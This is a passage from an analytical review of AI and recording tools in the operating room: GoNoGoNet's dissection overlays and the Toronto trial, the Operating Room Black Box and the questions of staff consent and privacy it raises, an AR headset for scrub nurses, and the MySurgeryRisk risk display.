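The six patients were 6% of those invited, so about 100 people were probably approached. People who volunteer for research may be more comfortable with new technology than other patients, and some of them may never have had an operation. The six were asked whether they would want to be told about the tool or to give consent, and why it should be treated differently from a new stapler. The results don't include their answers to these questions or quote any of them, but do note that patients shared the concern about overreliance.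 The framework recommends giving surgeons wording they can adapt when they tell patients about the tool.

Stopping after three interviews without a new theme is a reasonable rule for the staff as a whole, but the two engineers may not have raised everything other engineers would. Participants may also have been more polite about the tool than they would have been with outsiders, because Madani, who led GoNoGoNet's development, supervised the study, and Khalid, who led the analysis of the bile duct injuries, collected some of the data.

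The biggest limitation is that participants judged a demonstration. They could say they would want to toggle the overlay, but not whether they would remember to an hour into a difficult operation. Lia and colleagues call validation of the framework in practice "essential and ongoing," so there is no evidence yet that hospitals do better by following it.

### Tests with surgeons and in live operations

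Experiments with recorded video suggest that overlays can change surgeons' decisions, mostly for the better. Sonoda and colleagues showed ten trainees short clips, with and without their alert zone, and asked whether a marked spot was a safe place to start cutting. Correct answers rose from 58% without the zone (64% according to the paper's discussion section) to 90% with it. The clips came from easier operations, because the researchers had excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation. Cosma and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an overlay of anatomical landmarks changed 27% of surgeons' answers. Judges considered 70% of the changes safer, but the rest, about 8% of all answers, were not judged safer.

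There is much less evidence from live operations. Cosma and colleagues searched for studies up to August 15, 2026, and examined 39 reports on software that recognizes anatomy or checks safety in gallbladder surgery. Six were small tests in the operating room, and one followed a product after hospitals had started using it. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

The small tests mostly show that the software can keep up with the operation. Japanese researchers displayed anatomical landmarks to surgeons during 10 operations in one study and 20 in another. In Strasbourg, a system called SurgFlow analyzed three operations, but the surgeons didn't see its output. A model that checks the critical view agreed with surgeons in 39 of 40 planned operations, but the comparison relied on the surgeons' own reports. They reported achieving the view in 34 of the 40, a rate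 that the audits give good reason to doubt. Researchers have tried overlays in other operations too. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* presents software that labels 18 kinds of instrument and anatomy during stomach surgery. It also shows that the approach is feasible but doesn't establish a benefit.

The strongest result from routine use comes from SurgSmart, a platform for assessing the critical view in real time, described in *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026). According to Cosma and colleagues, scores for the quality of the view rose after three hospitals introduced it, and 15 of 18 surgeons improved. The study had no comparison group, so the surgeons may have improved because they knew that software was grading them. SurgSmart checks the view but doesn't mark where to dissect,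 so the result is only weak evidence about colored zones.

The evidence for using AI in teaching, which participants in the SMART-OR study also wanted, is somewhat better. Cosma and colleagues cite a randomized study of 18 surgeons in which AI-supported coaching helped them achieve the critical view more often. GoNoGoNet's developers have also put the zones into a mobile game for trainees, where a wrong prediction doesn't put a patient at risk. *Education in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes the game, LapBot Safe Chole.

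### The Toronto trial

The trial of GoNoGoNet itself started in September 2025, and ClinicalTrialsFinder still listed it as recruiting in June 2026. The registry entry, University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, describes a plan to randomize ten surgeons or advanced trainees, who will each perform five operations. (The entry gives the expected enrollment as 70, although ten surgeons and 50 patients make 60.) The AI group will see GoNoGoNet's colored zones and text feedback from DeepCVS on the three criteria of the critical view. Both appear on one monitor, and the surgeon can ask to switch between them or turn them off, which resembles the on-demand use some interviewed surgeons wanted.

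The main outcome is whether surgeons achieve the critical view. Experts will judge this from the recordings without knowing which group each operation belonged to, which is much better than asking the surgeons whether they achieved it. The researchers will also measure how much of the dissection took place above a safety line, collect the surgeons' opinions and check patients' records after 30 days.

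With 25 patients in each group, the trial is small even for its main outcome. If the AI tripled the rate of the critical view from 16% to 48%, as the five-second pause seems to have done, the trial would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the increase. That chance would be lower if each surgeon's results tend to be similar from patient to patient. The trial is far too small to detect an effect on bile duct injuries. Detecting a fall in major injuries from 0.3% to 0.15% would take nearly 16,000 patients in each group, even if the researchers randomized patients individually.

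A positive result would also not show whether surgeons need colored zones, because the AI group gets two models at once and the control group gets standard care with no planned pause. *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 40-participant trial run by IHU Strasbourg, is testing simpler software that reminds the surgeon to check the critical view before cutting the cystic duct. It began in April 2025 and was still recruiting in May 2026. If a well-timed reminder works about as well as the overlay, surgical teams could use it and avoid most of the arguments about colors, thresholds and second screens.

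The Toronto hospitals' fundraising arm, UHN Foundation, already tells donors that a program with green and red zones is in use in gallbladder and colorectal cancer surgery, "significantly reducing the chance of error" (*In skilled hands*). No published trial supports the claim about error.

The trial will also provide little evidence about the rest of the team. A research coordinator will run the software and take notes during each operation, but the registry entry lists only surgeons' opinions among the data to be collected. In routine use there would be no coordinator, and a nurse would probably have to start the system, fix it when it failed and switch the display whenever the surgeon asked. The trial won't show whether a nurse can do that alongside other work.

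## The Operating Room Black Box: consent to recording and expectations of AI

GoNoGoNet analyzes pictures of the patient's tissue. The Operating Room Black Box also records the surgical team, including what they say and when they enter or leave the room. Staff therefore have to decide separately whether to accept being recorded and whether the results are worth using. Several hospitals report that their staff came to accept the cameras. But surgeons at three academic centers found that the AI did less than they had expected, and there is no good evidence so far that the system reduces complications.

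### What the system records and who analyzes it

The idea for the Operating Room Black Box comes from aviation, where recorders let investigators reconstruct an accident without relying on anyone's memory. The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov invented the operating room version and founded Surgical Safety Technologies, which developed it. The American College of Surgeons traces his idea to his training in Copenhagen, where a simulator showed sharp differences in skill between surgeons. The first prototype went into St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto.

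The Operating Room Black Box records the whole room with panoramic cameras and ceiling microphones and adds readings from the anesthesia monitors, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*. In keyhole surgery, it also takes video from the camera inside the patient, according to *Bringing the patient voice into the operating room*. When Stanford Medicine (2022) announced the system's arrival in four of its operating rooms, it said the system also captures distractions and equipment faults. Researchers can collect even more personal data with wearable devices that track clinicians' heart rates, and so their stress, during surgery, according to U of T Magazine's *What Really Makes Surgery Safer*.

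All of this goes onto a single timeline. *Exploring stakeholder perceptions around implementation of the Operating Room Black Box* (Etherington, Usama and colleagues, 2019) describes the timeline as a way to study the events leading up to an error or a near miss. For example, a reviewer might see that a phone rang and two people came in during the minute before a surgeon nicked a blood vessel.

Algorithms do some of the analysis and expert raters do the rest, according to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (Boet, Etherington and colleagues, 2021). Newer modules automate narrower tasks. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* (Maikhuri, 2026) describes one that flags unusual operations for review and another that rates how well the team followed the safety checklist they go through together. Both help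 a team learn from past operations, whereas GoNoGoNet is meant to influence the operation in progress.

The results also go to people outside the operating room team. Advisory Board's *How 4 hospitals are improving their ORs with black box technology* (2024) describes graphs, timelines and clips for hospital personnel. Long Island Jewish Medical Center, part of Northwell Health, was the first US hospital to install the system, and CBS News reported that its recordings went to a Canadian company for analysis. Jarrett of Northwell told HealthLeaders that central analysis is more reliable and lets hospitals pool their cases. Central analysis also means that people outside the hospital handle the recordings, which a nurse who sees a camera on the ceiling might not realize.

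### How the system hides identities

Grantcharov soon realized that surgeons would use the system only if they felt protected from repercussions, according to MIT Technology Review. An algorithm therefore blurs faces and distorts voices, and the system deletes recordings within 30 days.

Blurring doesn't make people anonymous, though. Until the recording disappears, hospital administrators can still see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's medical record number. If a blurred figure contaminates a tray of instruments in Room 4 at 10:15 on a Tuesday, anyone with the staffing list may be able to identify that person. The list might show one scrub nurse and one circulating nurse for that room, and the figure's position beside the tray would show which of them it was.

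Staff are easier to identify when a hospital records only a few rooms, as they pointed out in Freyer's *Shining a glaring light on surgery* (2024), a *Boston Globe* report that Advisory Board summarizes. Faulkner Hospital in Boston was trying the system in two of its 16 operating rooms. Monthly totals would protect staff better than clips of single operations, but they wouldn't show what went wrong.

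| Concern | Protection | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Being recognized | Software blurs faces and distorts voices | The room, time and patient number can lead back to a name |
| Recordings surfacing years later | Deletion within 30 days | Administrators have access until then, and some results may be kept longer |
| Punishment for mistakes | Hospital leaders promise to study systems and teams, not individuals | The promise depends on the leaders keeping it |
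| Being recorded at all | At the Ottawa Hospital, staff and patients can opt out | Someone who opts out has to come forward |
| Being overheard | Hospitals in Brazil tested a version with cameras but no microphones | Reviewers lose what the team said |

Deleting recordings after 30 days eases the fear that lawyers or managers will use them, but it also limits what a hospital can learn. Researchers often count deaths and complications for 30 days after surgery, so the recording is deleted at about the time the count is complete. If an infection appears on day 25, the team has five days to find out about it and review the recording.

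The 30-day rule may not cover everything. Advisory Board reports that hospitals can follow their performance over time, so some scores or summaries presumably outlast the recordings. Maikhuri also describes a module that builds and stores a library of surgical videos. Before consenting, staff would need to know which files the hospital deletes and which it keeps. Laws and workplace agreements also affect what managers may do with those files.

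### Unplugged cameras

MIT Technology Review reports that many doctors and nurses boycotted the system at first. Some surgeons and other staff refused to work in rooms that had it. At one hospital, people turned cameras around or deliberately unplugged them, and surgeons there took up to six months to get used to the cameras. Resistance eased after managers explained to staff one by one how the system hides identities and deletes recordings.

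The explanations may have helped, but the cameras also became familiar over those months, and some objectors may have given up. Managers also can't learn much from an unplugged camera about why someone objected. Whoever unplugged it may have feared punishment, disliked being overheard, or doubted that the recordings would do any good, and explaining the blurring addresses only some of these concerns.

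Hospital leaders and staff have described the system's acceptance differently. William Daniel, the chief quality officer at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, told the *Globe* that staff quickly accepted the system as part of the culture once they knew how the hospital would use the data. Christopher Mantyh, a senior surgeon at Duke, which has the system in seven operating rooms, spoke of a sense that "Big Brother is watching." Janet Donovan, an operating room nurse at Faulkner and an officer of the nurses' bargaining committee there, said that nothing recorded "ever truly goes away." Douglas Smink, Faulkner's chief of surgery, replied that the hospital wanted to find common patterns, not single anyone out.

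Smink and Donovan could both be right. A chief of surgery can sincerely intend not to punish anyone, but a successor might decide to, and Donovan's members would still be on the recordings. In Brazil, doctors disliked microphones but were used to security cameras, so hospitals changed the equipment. Having no microphone in the room protects staff more than reassurance does, because it makes audio recording impossible.

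### Preparing a hospital in Ottawa

The best-documented introduction of the system took place at the Ottawa Hospital in Canada. Sylvain Boet, an anesthesiologist and researcher there, first discussed introducing it with a hospital leader in December 2015. The next month, a committee of senior surgeons, nurses and anesthesiologists approved the idea of a pilot. The system went into one operating room in June 2018, and the researchers began collecting study data in January 2019.

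Before the Black Box was installed, Etherington and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians, nine hospital leaders and 15 patients about whether they would support research with it. Research assistants without clinical backgrounds did the interviews, so that staff would feel free to criticize. The researchers sorted the answers into 14 kinds of influence on behavior, such as knowledge, emotion and the opinions of colleagues.

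Most people in all three groups supported the plan, but clinicians had the most doubts. Many surgeons expected people to be less relaxed and to treat each other differently. Surgeons were also the main group worried about delays, pressure, punishment and lawsuits. All the nurses expected more professional behavior in the room. Etherington and colleagues suggest that surgeons feel more exposed to legal action. Nurses may also have hoped that cameras would restrain rude colleagues. The difference between professions is worth studying further, but the sample of nine surgeons, four anesthesiologists and four nurses was too small to measure it.

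Hospital leaders were the most enthusiastic group, and most of them found the decision easy. Etherington and colleagues acknowledge that these leaders had been involved from the start and had already put resources into the project. Some leaders warned that the system would fail if the hospital used it to punish people.

Many clinicians said they would take part because they knew and trusted the project's leader, Boet, who was also a senior member of the team that ran the interviews. That trust may have been well deserved, but another hospital would not gain it by buying the cameras. Clinicians might answer very differently if the request came from an unpopular manager.

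### Consent without a signature

Ottawa's consent rules came from discussions among clinicians, patients and the research ethics board. A study needs written consent if it tests a treatment or other change, or if it collects personal details. For purely observational studies that collect no identifying information, the hospital relies on implied consent, which means it records people unless they object.

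The ethics board allowed this only if the hospital told people about the recording. Patients can learn about it from posters and pamphlets at the clinic they visit in the weeks before surgery, and staff get emails. A sign hangs on the operating room door, and the team confirms the recording at its safety briefing before the operation. Patients and clinicians have four chances to opt out, the last up to 48 hours after surgery.

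When a patient suddenly deteriorates, many people in masks rush in, and nobody can ask each of them for permission to record. The board decided to include recordings of these emergencies because they are so valuable for learning, but clinicians could still withdraw them within 48 hours.

The 48-hour window protects people who realise only afterwards that they have something to regret. But silence is weak evidence of agreement. A junior nurse who dislikes the microphones may not want to say so in front of the surgeon at a briefing. Opting out quietly afterwards is easier, but the nurse still has to contact someone and fill in a form.

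Opting out can also distort the research. Suppose that a single refusal stops the recording, and that six staff and the patient each refuse 5% of the time, independently. All seven would agree about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), so the hospital would lose nearly a third of its recordings. The lost operations might also be atypical, since people may be more likely to refuse when a team gets on badly or the case looks difficult. Boet and colleagues list the unpredictable participation rate among the barriers they faced.

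### What the champions did

Boet's team recruited ten clinicians from nursing, anesthesia and surgery as champions, meaning respected colleagues who promote a project within their own profession. The champions passed on information, answered questions and appeared in a video about the purpose of the research. The researchers believed that people would raise concerns more freely with a peer than with the research team. The researchers handled the opt-out paperwork so that the champions wouldn't have to.

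The champions also contributed to grant applications and study plans, which gave them some influence over what the recordings were for. But the team had invited them because they already supported the idea, and supporters can explain a system well but are poorly placed to find reasons against it. A hospital that also wanted criticism could give a skeptical surgeon or a union representative the same access to the plans. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much difference the champions made.

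The interviews had more influence on how the hospital explained the system than on what the system did. The team used them to write a page of frequently asked questions and to choose messages for the information campaign. Two patient advisors helped decide what the posters and pamphlets should say. The team held 23 formal meetings, presentations and other activities, which reached more than 200 people.

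Introducing the Black Box took 15 months instead of the six the researchers expected, and much of the delay was unrelated to staff attitudes. The hospital and its research institute had no established way to put a new technology into clinical use together, and it wasn't clear whose contract office should lead the negotiations. The project also had to compete for money during budget cuts. The researchers had a grant for the equipment but hadn't foreseen the cost of engineering work or of closing the operating room for a week.

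Boet and colleagues call the introduction successful because the hospital installed the system and began collecting data. Consultation worked by that standard, but installing a system doesn't mean it has been adopted, and the paper doesn't report whether the recordings changed care. Grantcharov, a co-author, owns shares in the company, as the paper discloses.

### What larger surveys found

Surveys give a better idea of how common these worries are.

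Nippak, Ross and colleagues surveyed 50 nurses at an Ontario hospital in the summer of 2022 for *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* (2025). A French team collected answers from 831 professionals and patients between April 2023 and July 2024 for *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*. *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room* reports a survey across several disciplines on recording in general, with about 679 respondents, judging by its percentages.

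| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 50 nurses | On the whole they somewhat agreed that the system could improve safety culture; 88% had no experience of it |
| France | About 378 anesthesia professionals, 321 surgical professionals and 132 patients | 81% of professionals saw educational benefits; 78% had privacy concerns |
| Cross-disciplinary | About 679 people | 53% objected to recording because of liability, 37% to being recognizable, and 36% in connection with quality of care |

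If both French percentages refer to the same group of professionals, at least 58% of them both saw educational benefits and had privacy concerns. It would therefore be a mistake to divide staff into supporters and opponents, because many who support recording probably also want stronger protections.

In the cross-disciplinary survey, more people objected to recording because of liability than because someone might recognize them, which suggests that blurring faces addresses the smaller concern. A patient who sues already knows who the surgeon was, so blurring the surgeon's face offers little protection in court. Deleting recordings after 30 days helps more, unless a legal claim or a request for the recording arrives before then.

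Experience doesn't have a consistent effect. In Ontario, nurses with less than 20 years of experience gave higher average ratings on nine questions than those with more. In the cross-disciplinary survey, 69% of specialists with five years' experience or less objected to recording in connection with the quality of care, compared with 32% of those with at least 20 years. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions and professions were different and a newly qualified surgeon may like technology but still fear being judged on video.

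Staff attitudes may also vary by country. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* describes a Danish survey in which staff were on average neutral or positive and had little concern about data safety. In a similar Canadian study, staff were more worried about data safety and lawsuits. A company therefore can't assume reassurances written for one country will work in another.

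It is hard to know how well these samples represent all staff. The abstract of the Ontario study gives no response rate. Fifty replies from a department of 60 nurses would be convincing, but 50 from a department of 300 might come mostly from people with strong opinions or an interest in technology. The French team sent out its questionnaires through professional societies and patient associations, so there is usually no reliable count of how many people received them.

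### What surgeons expected and what they got

The Ontario nurses were mostly judging a system they had never used. In *Expectations vs Reality of an Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence Intervention* (*JAMA Surgery*, January 2026), Thornton, Cher and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the system's introduction at three large academic centers. ReachMD's *Gaps Between Expectations and Reality for an Intraoperative AI Intervention* (2026) notes that the study relied on participants' accounts rather than tests of the system's performance.

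According to Maikhuri, 17 of the 30 surgeons (57%) were neutral about the technology, 11 (37%) were positive and two (7%) were negative. The researchers chose interviewees through a screening survey, so these percentages may not reflect opinion among all surgeons at the three centers. Few surgeons in this group were hostile, and few were as enthusiastic as hospital leaders in Ottawa had been before installation.

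Participants described four gaps between what they expected and what they got. One was that the AI needed a lot more training before it was usable. Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, explained in HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR* that language models learn mainly from text, while an operating room produces many streams of information at once. Several people talk across each other for different purposes, and software has to work out who is speaking to whom and why, which is much harder than counting how often a door opens.

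Participants also found it slow and difficult to get data on their cases. Because recordings are kept only briefly, a surgeon who waits three weeks for one could have little time left to study it. Maikhuri adds that slow turnaround limits the use of the results in real time. Surgeons who have to keep requesting their own data may give up while the cameras continue recording, so the number of hours recorded is a poor measure of adoption. Counting the cases reviewed and the changes that followed would be more informative.

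The third gap was the system's limited ability to predict complications after surgery. Surgeons had some reason to expect more, since CBS News had told viewers that the system could use algorithms to predict a mistake and alert the surgeon.

Prediction is difficult partly because serious events are rare. Jarrett gave HealthLeaders the example of a near miss that happens once in 300 operations. A hospital that records 150 operations has about a 39% chance of capturing at least one (1 − (299/300)¹⁵⁰). If six such hospitals pool their 900 recordings, the chance rises to about 95%, and they can expect to find three on average.

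But three near misses are far too few to show what causes them. If a phone rings in half of all operations, there is a one in eight chance that it rang in all three by luck alone. If the system tracks 20 such events, each unrelated to near misses and occurring in half of operations, two or three will probably occur in every near miss and look like warning signs. Balentine therefore says that linking behavior during surgery to patients' outcomes will take many cases from many institutions.

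The fourth gap, a shortage of published papers and other academic results, matters less to patients. It may still affect adoption, because surgeons at academic centers are expected to publish and may have put up with the cameras partly in the hope of getting research data. Maikhuri suggests that studies of communication and training would be more productive for these surgeons than studies of rare complications.

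The three centers chose different modules, matched them to different local goals and explained them in different ways, and Balentine says this affected how surgeons received the system. Yet surgeons misunderstood what it could do even where leaders had invested heavily in education and openness. Balentine blames the assumption that "It's AI, so it must do everything." Ottawa's careful information campaign answered questions about privacy and purpose, but such a campaign could leave this assumption uncorrected. Showing surgeons how the AI performs on their own recordings, including its mistakes, might correct it better than a poster.

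Maikhuri recommends small pilots, which a hospital can stop cheaply if the system proves ineffective. These are good for testing whether staff can access their data and whether the AI's labels are correct. For the reasons above, they can't test how well the AI predicts complications.

The study did not include nurses, anesthesia clinicians or patients as separate groups, although some of the implementation leaders may have come from nursing or anesthesia. This is a serious omission because the system records everyone in the room. A surgeon disappointed by the lack of published papers and a nurse worried about discipline need different things from it. The nurses in Ottawa had been among the system's strongest supporters, but the study does not show whether they would have remained so after using it. All three hospitals were large academic centers, so the findings may not apply to smaller hospitals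 with fewer technical staff.

### Evidence that surgery becomes safer

Hospitals have used the recordings to find problems. At Duke, the recordings showed that staff weren't following the exact steps for preparing patients' skin before an incision, and Advisory Board reports that the hospital quickly dealt with it. Mantyh said the team had believed it was doing this correctly, so interviews would probably have missed the mistake. Duke's doctors also use the data to check whether patients get antibiotics on time and to reduce the time rooms stand empty.

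Chikezie, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) combined 120 recordings from four hospitals with interviews of clinicians to identify the conditions that create risk and the behavior that helps teams recover.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duke corrected its skin preparation | A hospital's own account | Whether infections fell |
| Duke monitors antibiotic timing and empty rooms | Doctors' reports | How much would have improved anyway |
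| Recordings reveal risks and good recoveries | 120 recordings and interviews | Whether acting on them helps patients |

Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, searched for all clinical studies of recorders that combine several kinds of data. They found 17, all of which used the Operating Room Black Box. Most were preliminary. Among the studies whose sizes are easy to compare, the largest was an interventional study by Al Abbas and colleagues with 3,879 patients, but several others had fewer than 60 and one had a single patient.

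Siegel and colleagues judged ten of the 17 studies to have a low risk of bias overall. They could pool results on adverse events and distractions, but only without comparison groups. The pooled figures for distractions agreed with earlier research, which is a good sign that the system measures them properly. This agreement is evidence of technical performance more than of clinical benefit.

Siegel and colleagues also warn of the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. If a team follows the checklist more carefully in its first month with cameras, the improvement may come from the cameras themselves and fade as people forget about them. A hospital could check by measuring again after a year. It would also need comparison rooms or hospitals, because other safety efforts could explain an improvement that lasts.

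Maikhuri writes that evidence shows the system can improve outcomes, but these studies don't show that if "outcomes" means patient outcomes. MIT Technology Review reported that some hospitals had been hard to persuade because of the lack of large, peer-reviewed studies showing fewer complications or deaths. Celia Divino, chief of general surgery at Mount Sinai in New York, asked what a hospital is supposed to do with so much data.

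The developer's financial interest is another reason to want independent trials. Grantcharov, the system's inventor, is an author of both Chikezie and colleagues' study and the Ottawa paper, and he stands to gain if hospitals read a successful installation as proof of safer surgery. His involvement doesn't make their findings wrong, and an inventor often knows a system best. The interviews in Ottawa are less exposed to this problem, since Grantcharov wasn't an author of that study and the researchers declared no competing interests.

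HealthLeaders reports that the equipment costs $100,000 per operating room, so equipping all 16 rooms at a hospital like Faulkner would cost about $1.6 million before any building work. A trained observer could also have noticed the faulty skin preparation at Duke, though an observer can't attend every operation and may influence the team as much as a camera does. Balentine expects the early gains to come from checklists, the handling of tissue specimens, education and regular feedback to staff. A trial could test what the recordings add by giving some hospitals feedback from the Black Box and others the same kind of feedback from human observers.

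## An instrument guide for scrub nurses and a risk display for surgeons

Staff at the Ottawa Hospital could influence how the hospital explained the Operating Room Black Box, but they couldn't change much about the product, which was already finished. Two other projects consulted future users while the design was still open. In Germany, researchers developed a headset that shows scrub nurses how to assemble surgical instruments. In simulated surgery, it saved nurses time and effort but did not reduce their errors. At the University of Florida, a team is designing a screen that shows surgeons and anesthesiologists a patient's risk of complications. This project is at an earlier stage, and the doctors consulted commented on a demonstration with made-up patient data.

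| | Instrument guide | Risk display |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Scrub nurses | Surgeons and anesthesiologists |
| First consultation | 10 people in interviews, 19 in a workshop, two operations observed | 20 doctors in five focus groups and six interviews |
| Main need | Instructions that nobody has to touch | Risks that someone can reduce |
| Features | Pointers to parts, animated steps, control by gaze and foot pedal | Requests so far, including "what-if" questions and the age of the data |
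| Test with users | 29 scrub nurses in simulated knee surgery | Think-aloud sessions planned |

### A manual that the scrub nurse can't touch

Joint replacement and spine surgery require large sets of instruments, which differ between manufacturers and often come in pieces. The scrub nurse assembles them during the operation and passes them to the surgeon in the right order. A nurse who can't remember how two parts fit together needs the manual, which is usually on paper and isn't sterile, so the circulating nurse has to fetch it, find the page and read out or explain the steps. *Einblicke in nutzerzentrierte Entwicklungsprozesse von KI-basierten Augmented Reality (AR) Visualisierungen im Operationssaal* (Fitzner and Enste, 2025), a report on the headset project, describes how the pressure in the room can rise in the meantime.

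In *Requirement analysis for an AI-based AR assistance system for surgical tools*, Cramer, Kucharski and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace the paper manual with augmented reality (AR), which adds computer images to the wearer's view. They interviewed four scrub nurses, three people from the department that sterilizes instruments, two representatives of manufacturers and a surgeon. They then watched two knee replacements and held a workshop.

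Nobody needed a manual in either operation, because the team knew the procedure well. Researchers who relied on observation alone could have concluded there was no problem to solve. The interviews revealed situations that hadn't come up in the two routine operations, such as a nurse replacing a sick colleague at short notice in an unfamiliar procedure. But they couldn't show how often such situations arise, which a hospital would want to know before buying headsets.

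Cramer and colleagues identified 12 problems. Some manuals were available only in English. Others were written for surgeons and showed only the finished instrument, so nurses had to work out from a picture how to assemble it. Training sometimes took place months before a nurse first used a set, and nurses couldn't choose which operations a manufacturer's representative would attend. A headset might help with all of these problems, but a hospital could address some without one by scheduling training closer to the first operation or letting nurses book the representative.

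All the participants liked the idea of a headset, but the project had been about a headset from the start. Only three of the 19 workshop participants were scrub nurses, while six were surgeons and five were manufacturers' representatives. When people can compare several solutions, they don't always choose the most advanced. *From Enhancing Individual to Team Capacities* (Cormi, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2025) describes two workshops in France where 34 surgeons, engineers, researchers and others discussed generative AI and digital twins, which are virtual models kept up to date with live data. For preparing instrument trays, participants considered a digital twin excessive and preferred a simple list of what the day's operations would need.

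### Designing for sterile hands and a noisy room

Sterility rules out a paper manual or an ordinary touchscreen, but a headset isn't sterile either. *Development and Pre-Clinical Analysis of Spatiotemporal-Aware Augmented Reality in Orthopedic Interventions* argues that hospitals could treat it like a surgeon's headlamp or magnifying glasses, which don't need sterilizing because they stay out of the operating field. But a scrub nurse who pushed a slipping headset back into place would contaminate a glove, so participants in the German study wanted it to sit firmly, fit over ordinary glasses and not fog up. They also wanted its use to be optional. If a nurse decides to wear it halfway through an operation, though, someone else has to put it on them, probably the circulating nurse, whose time the headset was supposed to save.

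People often control AR headsets with hand gestures, but a scrub nurse's hands are usually full, and a wide gesture could brush against something unsterile. Voice control would leave the hands free, but participants rejected both voice control and warning tones because talking and equipment already make the room noisy. They preferred to control the headset with their eyes and to receive signals as images, or possibly as a vibration at the temple. One drawback of eye control is that people look at many things they don't intend to select. Participants suggested adding a foot switch for some situations.

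Space is also limited. Cables could trip someone, so the headset needs a long-lasting battery. A wall screen needs no battery but may be too far from the instrument table, and Cramer and colleagues found that staff had to walk to fixed screens. The headset's camera captures only what is in front of the nurse, so the researchers added fixed overhead cameras pointed at the instruments. A hospital would have to install and maintain these cameras.

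The surgeon in the interviews said the main challenge with instruments was having the right one in the right place at the right time. Participants therefore wanted the software to recognize the phase of the operation and show the nurse the next steps in advance. They also suggested linking the nurse's headset to one worn by the surgeon. Both ideas depend on reliable phase recognition, because software that switches back and forth between two phases could show instructions for the wrong instrument. In the version that researchers later tested, the nurse decides when to move to the next step, which is less ambitious but avoids this problem.

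The scrub nurses in this project could comment on the display itself because they would be the ones looking at it, whereas the nurses interviewed about GoNoGoNet mostly discussed setup.

### From a nurse's complaint to a measured result

One of the nurses' complaints is easy to follow through the project.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the work | A scrub nurse has to ask a colleague to turn back to the beginning of the manual |
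| Requirement | The scrub nurse can control the instructions without hands or voice |
| Prototype | The nurse moves between steps by looking at the display and pressing a foot pedal |
| Measurable check | Time, errors and workload, compared with a paper manual |

The project team asked users for feedback on two intermediate versions before the final test. Fitzner and Enste report that eye control worked very well. But some display colors were too similar to those of surgical drapes, and the text was too small. These faults are easy to miss at a desk, and the team could still fix them without much work.

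Li, Kreimeier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly*, then tested the headset with 29 scrub nurses with six months to 32 years of operating room experience. Each nurse assisted with two parts of a simulated knee replacement, preparing the shin bone and the thigh bone, and used the headset for one and a paper manual for the other. Each part involved 25 to 30 pieces. The headset showed which pieces to pick up and animated how they fit together.

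| Measure | Paper manual | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time (calculated from the reported saving) | About 22 minutes | About 18 minutes |
| Mental demand, 0 to 100 | 76 | 43 |
| Time pressure, 0 to 100 | 73 | 33 |
| Frustration, 0 to 100 | 68 | 34 |
| Physical demand, 0 to 100 | 35 | 27 (not significantly different) |
| Errors | | No significant difference |

The 21% time saving is good evidence that the headset helps nurses who don't know the instruments. The headset mainly helped nurses who had used the set fewer than about four times, and 22 of the 29 nurses had used it three times or fewer, so the average saving would be smaller in a hospital where most nurses know the set well. The nurses Fitzner and Enste's team interviewed expected the same, and warned that the headset could get in the way in an emergency, when the team may have to depart from the standard assembly.

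The test can't show that augmented reality was necessary. A tablet in a sterile cover, with the same animations and a foot pedal, might have saved as much time at a lower cost. Cramer and colleagues object that with such displays the nurse still has to search for the right page. A test with three groups could measure how much that matters.

Total time is also an indirect measure of the original complaint. It would be more direct to measure how often the scrub nurse had to ask a colleague for help, or how long the circulating nurse was occupied. But nurses told the researchers they felt more independent with the headset, which suggests that it met the need.

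Errors may not have improved because the system didn't warn nurses when they assembled something incorrectly. Instructions can help a nurse work faster without showing that a part isn't fully attached. Participants in the first study had asked for a warning, and the 12 scrub staff interviewed in the project's last round, who had tried the system, still wanted one. Some suggested a prompt such as "it must click."

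Checking the assembly would be difficult for the software. A surgeon in the first study doubted that it could tell silver parts apart on a silver tray. Li and colleagues trained the software on artificial images made from scans of the instruments, so they didn't have to label thousands of photographs by hand. The software outperformed an established method but could still misjudge a camera's position by nearly seven centimeters. On a crowded tray, an error of a few centimeters could direct a nurse to the neighboring part. The software also updated the positions of objects only every three seconds. Participants noticed delays and inaccurate pointers. They also still had concerns about sterility, comfort and the narrow field of view, so the next test would have to take place in real operations.

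### What makes a risk score actionable

The Florida system, MySurgeryRisk, uses hospital records to estimate a patient's risk of nine outcomes after surgery, including sepsis, kidney injury, a long stay in intensive care and death. Its developers had already trained the model on more than 60,000 patients when Davidson, Ray and colleagues asked doctors how they would use it (*Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, 2025). The doctors could therefore influence the display more easily than the choice of outcomes.

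The 20 participants were 16 surgeons and four anesthesiologists, and 11 of the 20 were still in training. Before demonstrating the display, the researchers described a 67-year-old smoker with diabetes who needed part of his pancreas removed, and asked the doctors what they would want to know and do. Asking about the doctors' work first made it easier to discover needs that the prototype didn't address. For example, doctors considered it important to know how far a patient can walk, but hospital records rarely contain this information.

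Most participants already knew a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which requires someone to type in 20 facts about the patient. Because this takes time, they used it mainly for patients they already thought were at high risk. An automatic score could reveal a risk nobody had suspected. But one surgeon said that "just knowing that it's higher and not understanding what it is" would not help. Participants wanted to see which risks they could reduce, for instance by controlling a patient's blood sugar before the operation. Several thought the display would otherwise be another alert that people ignore.

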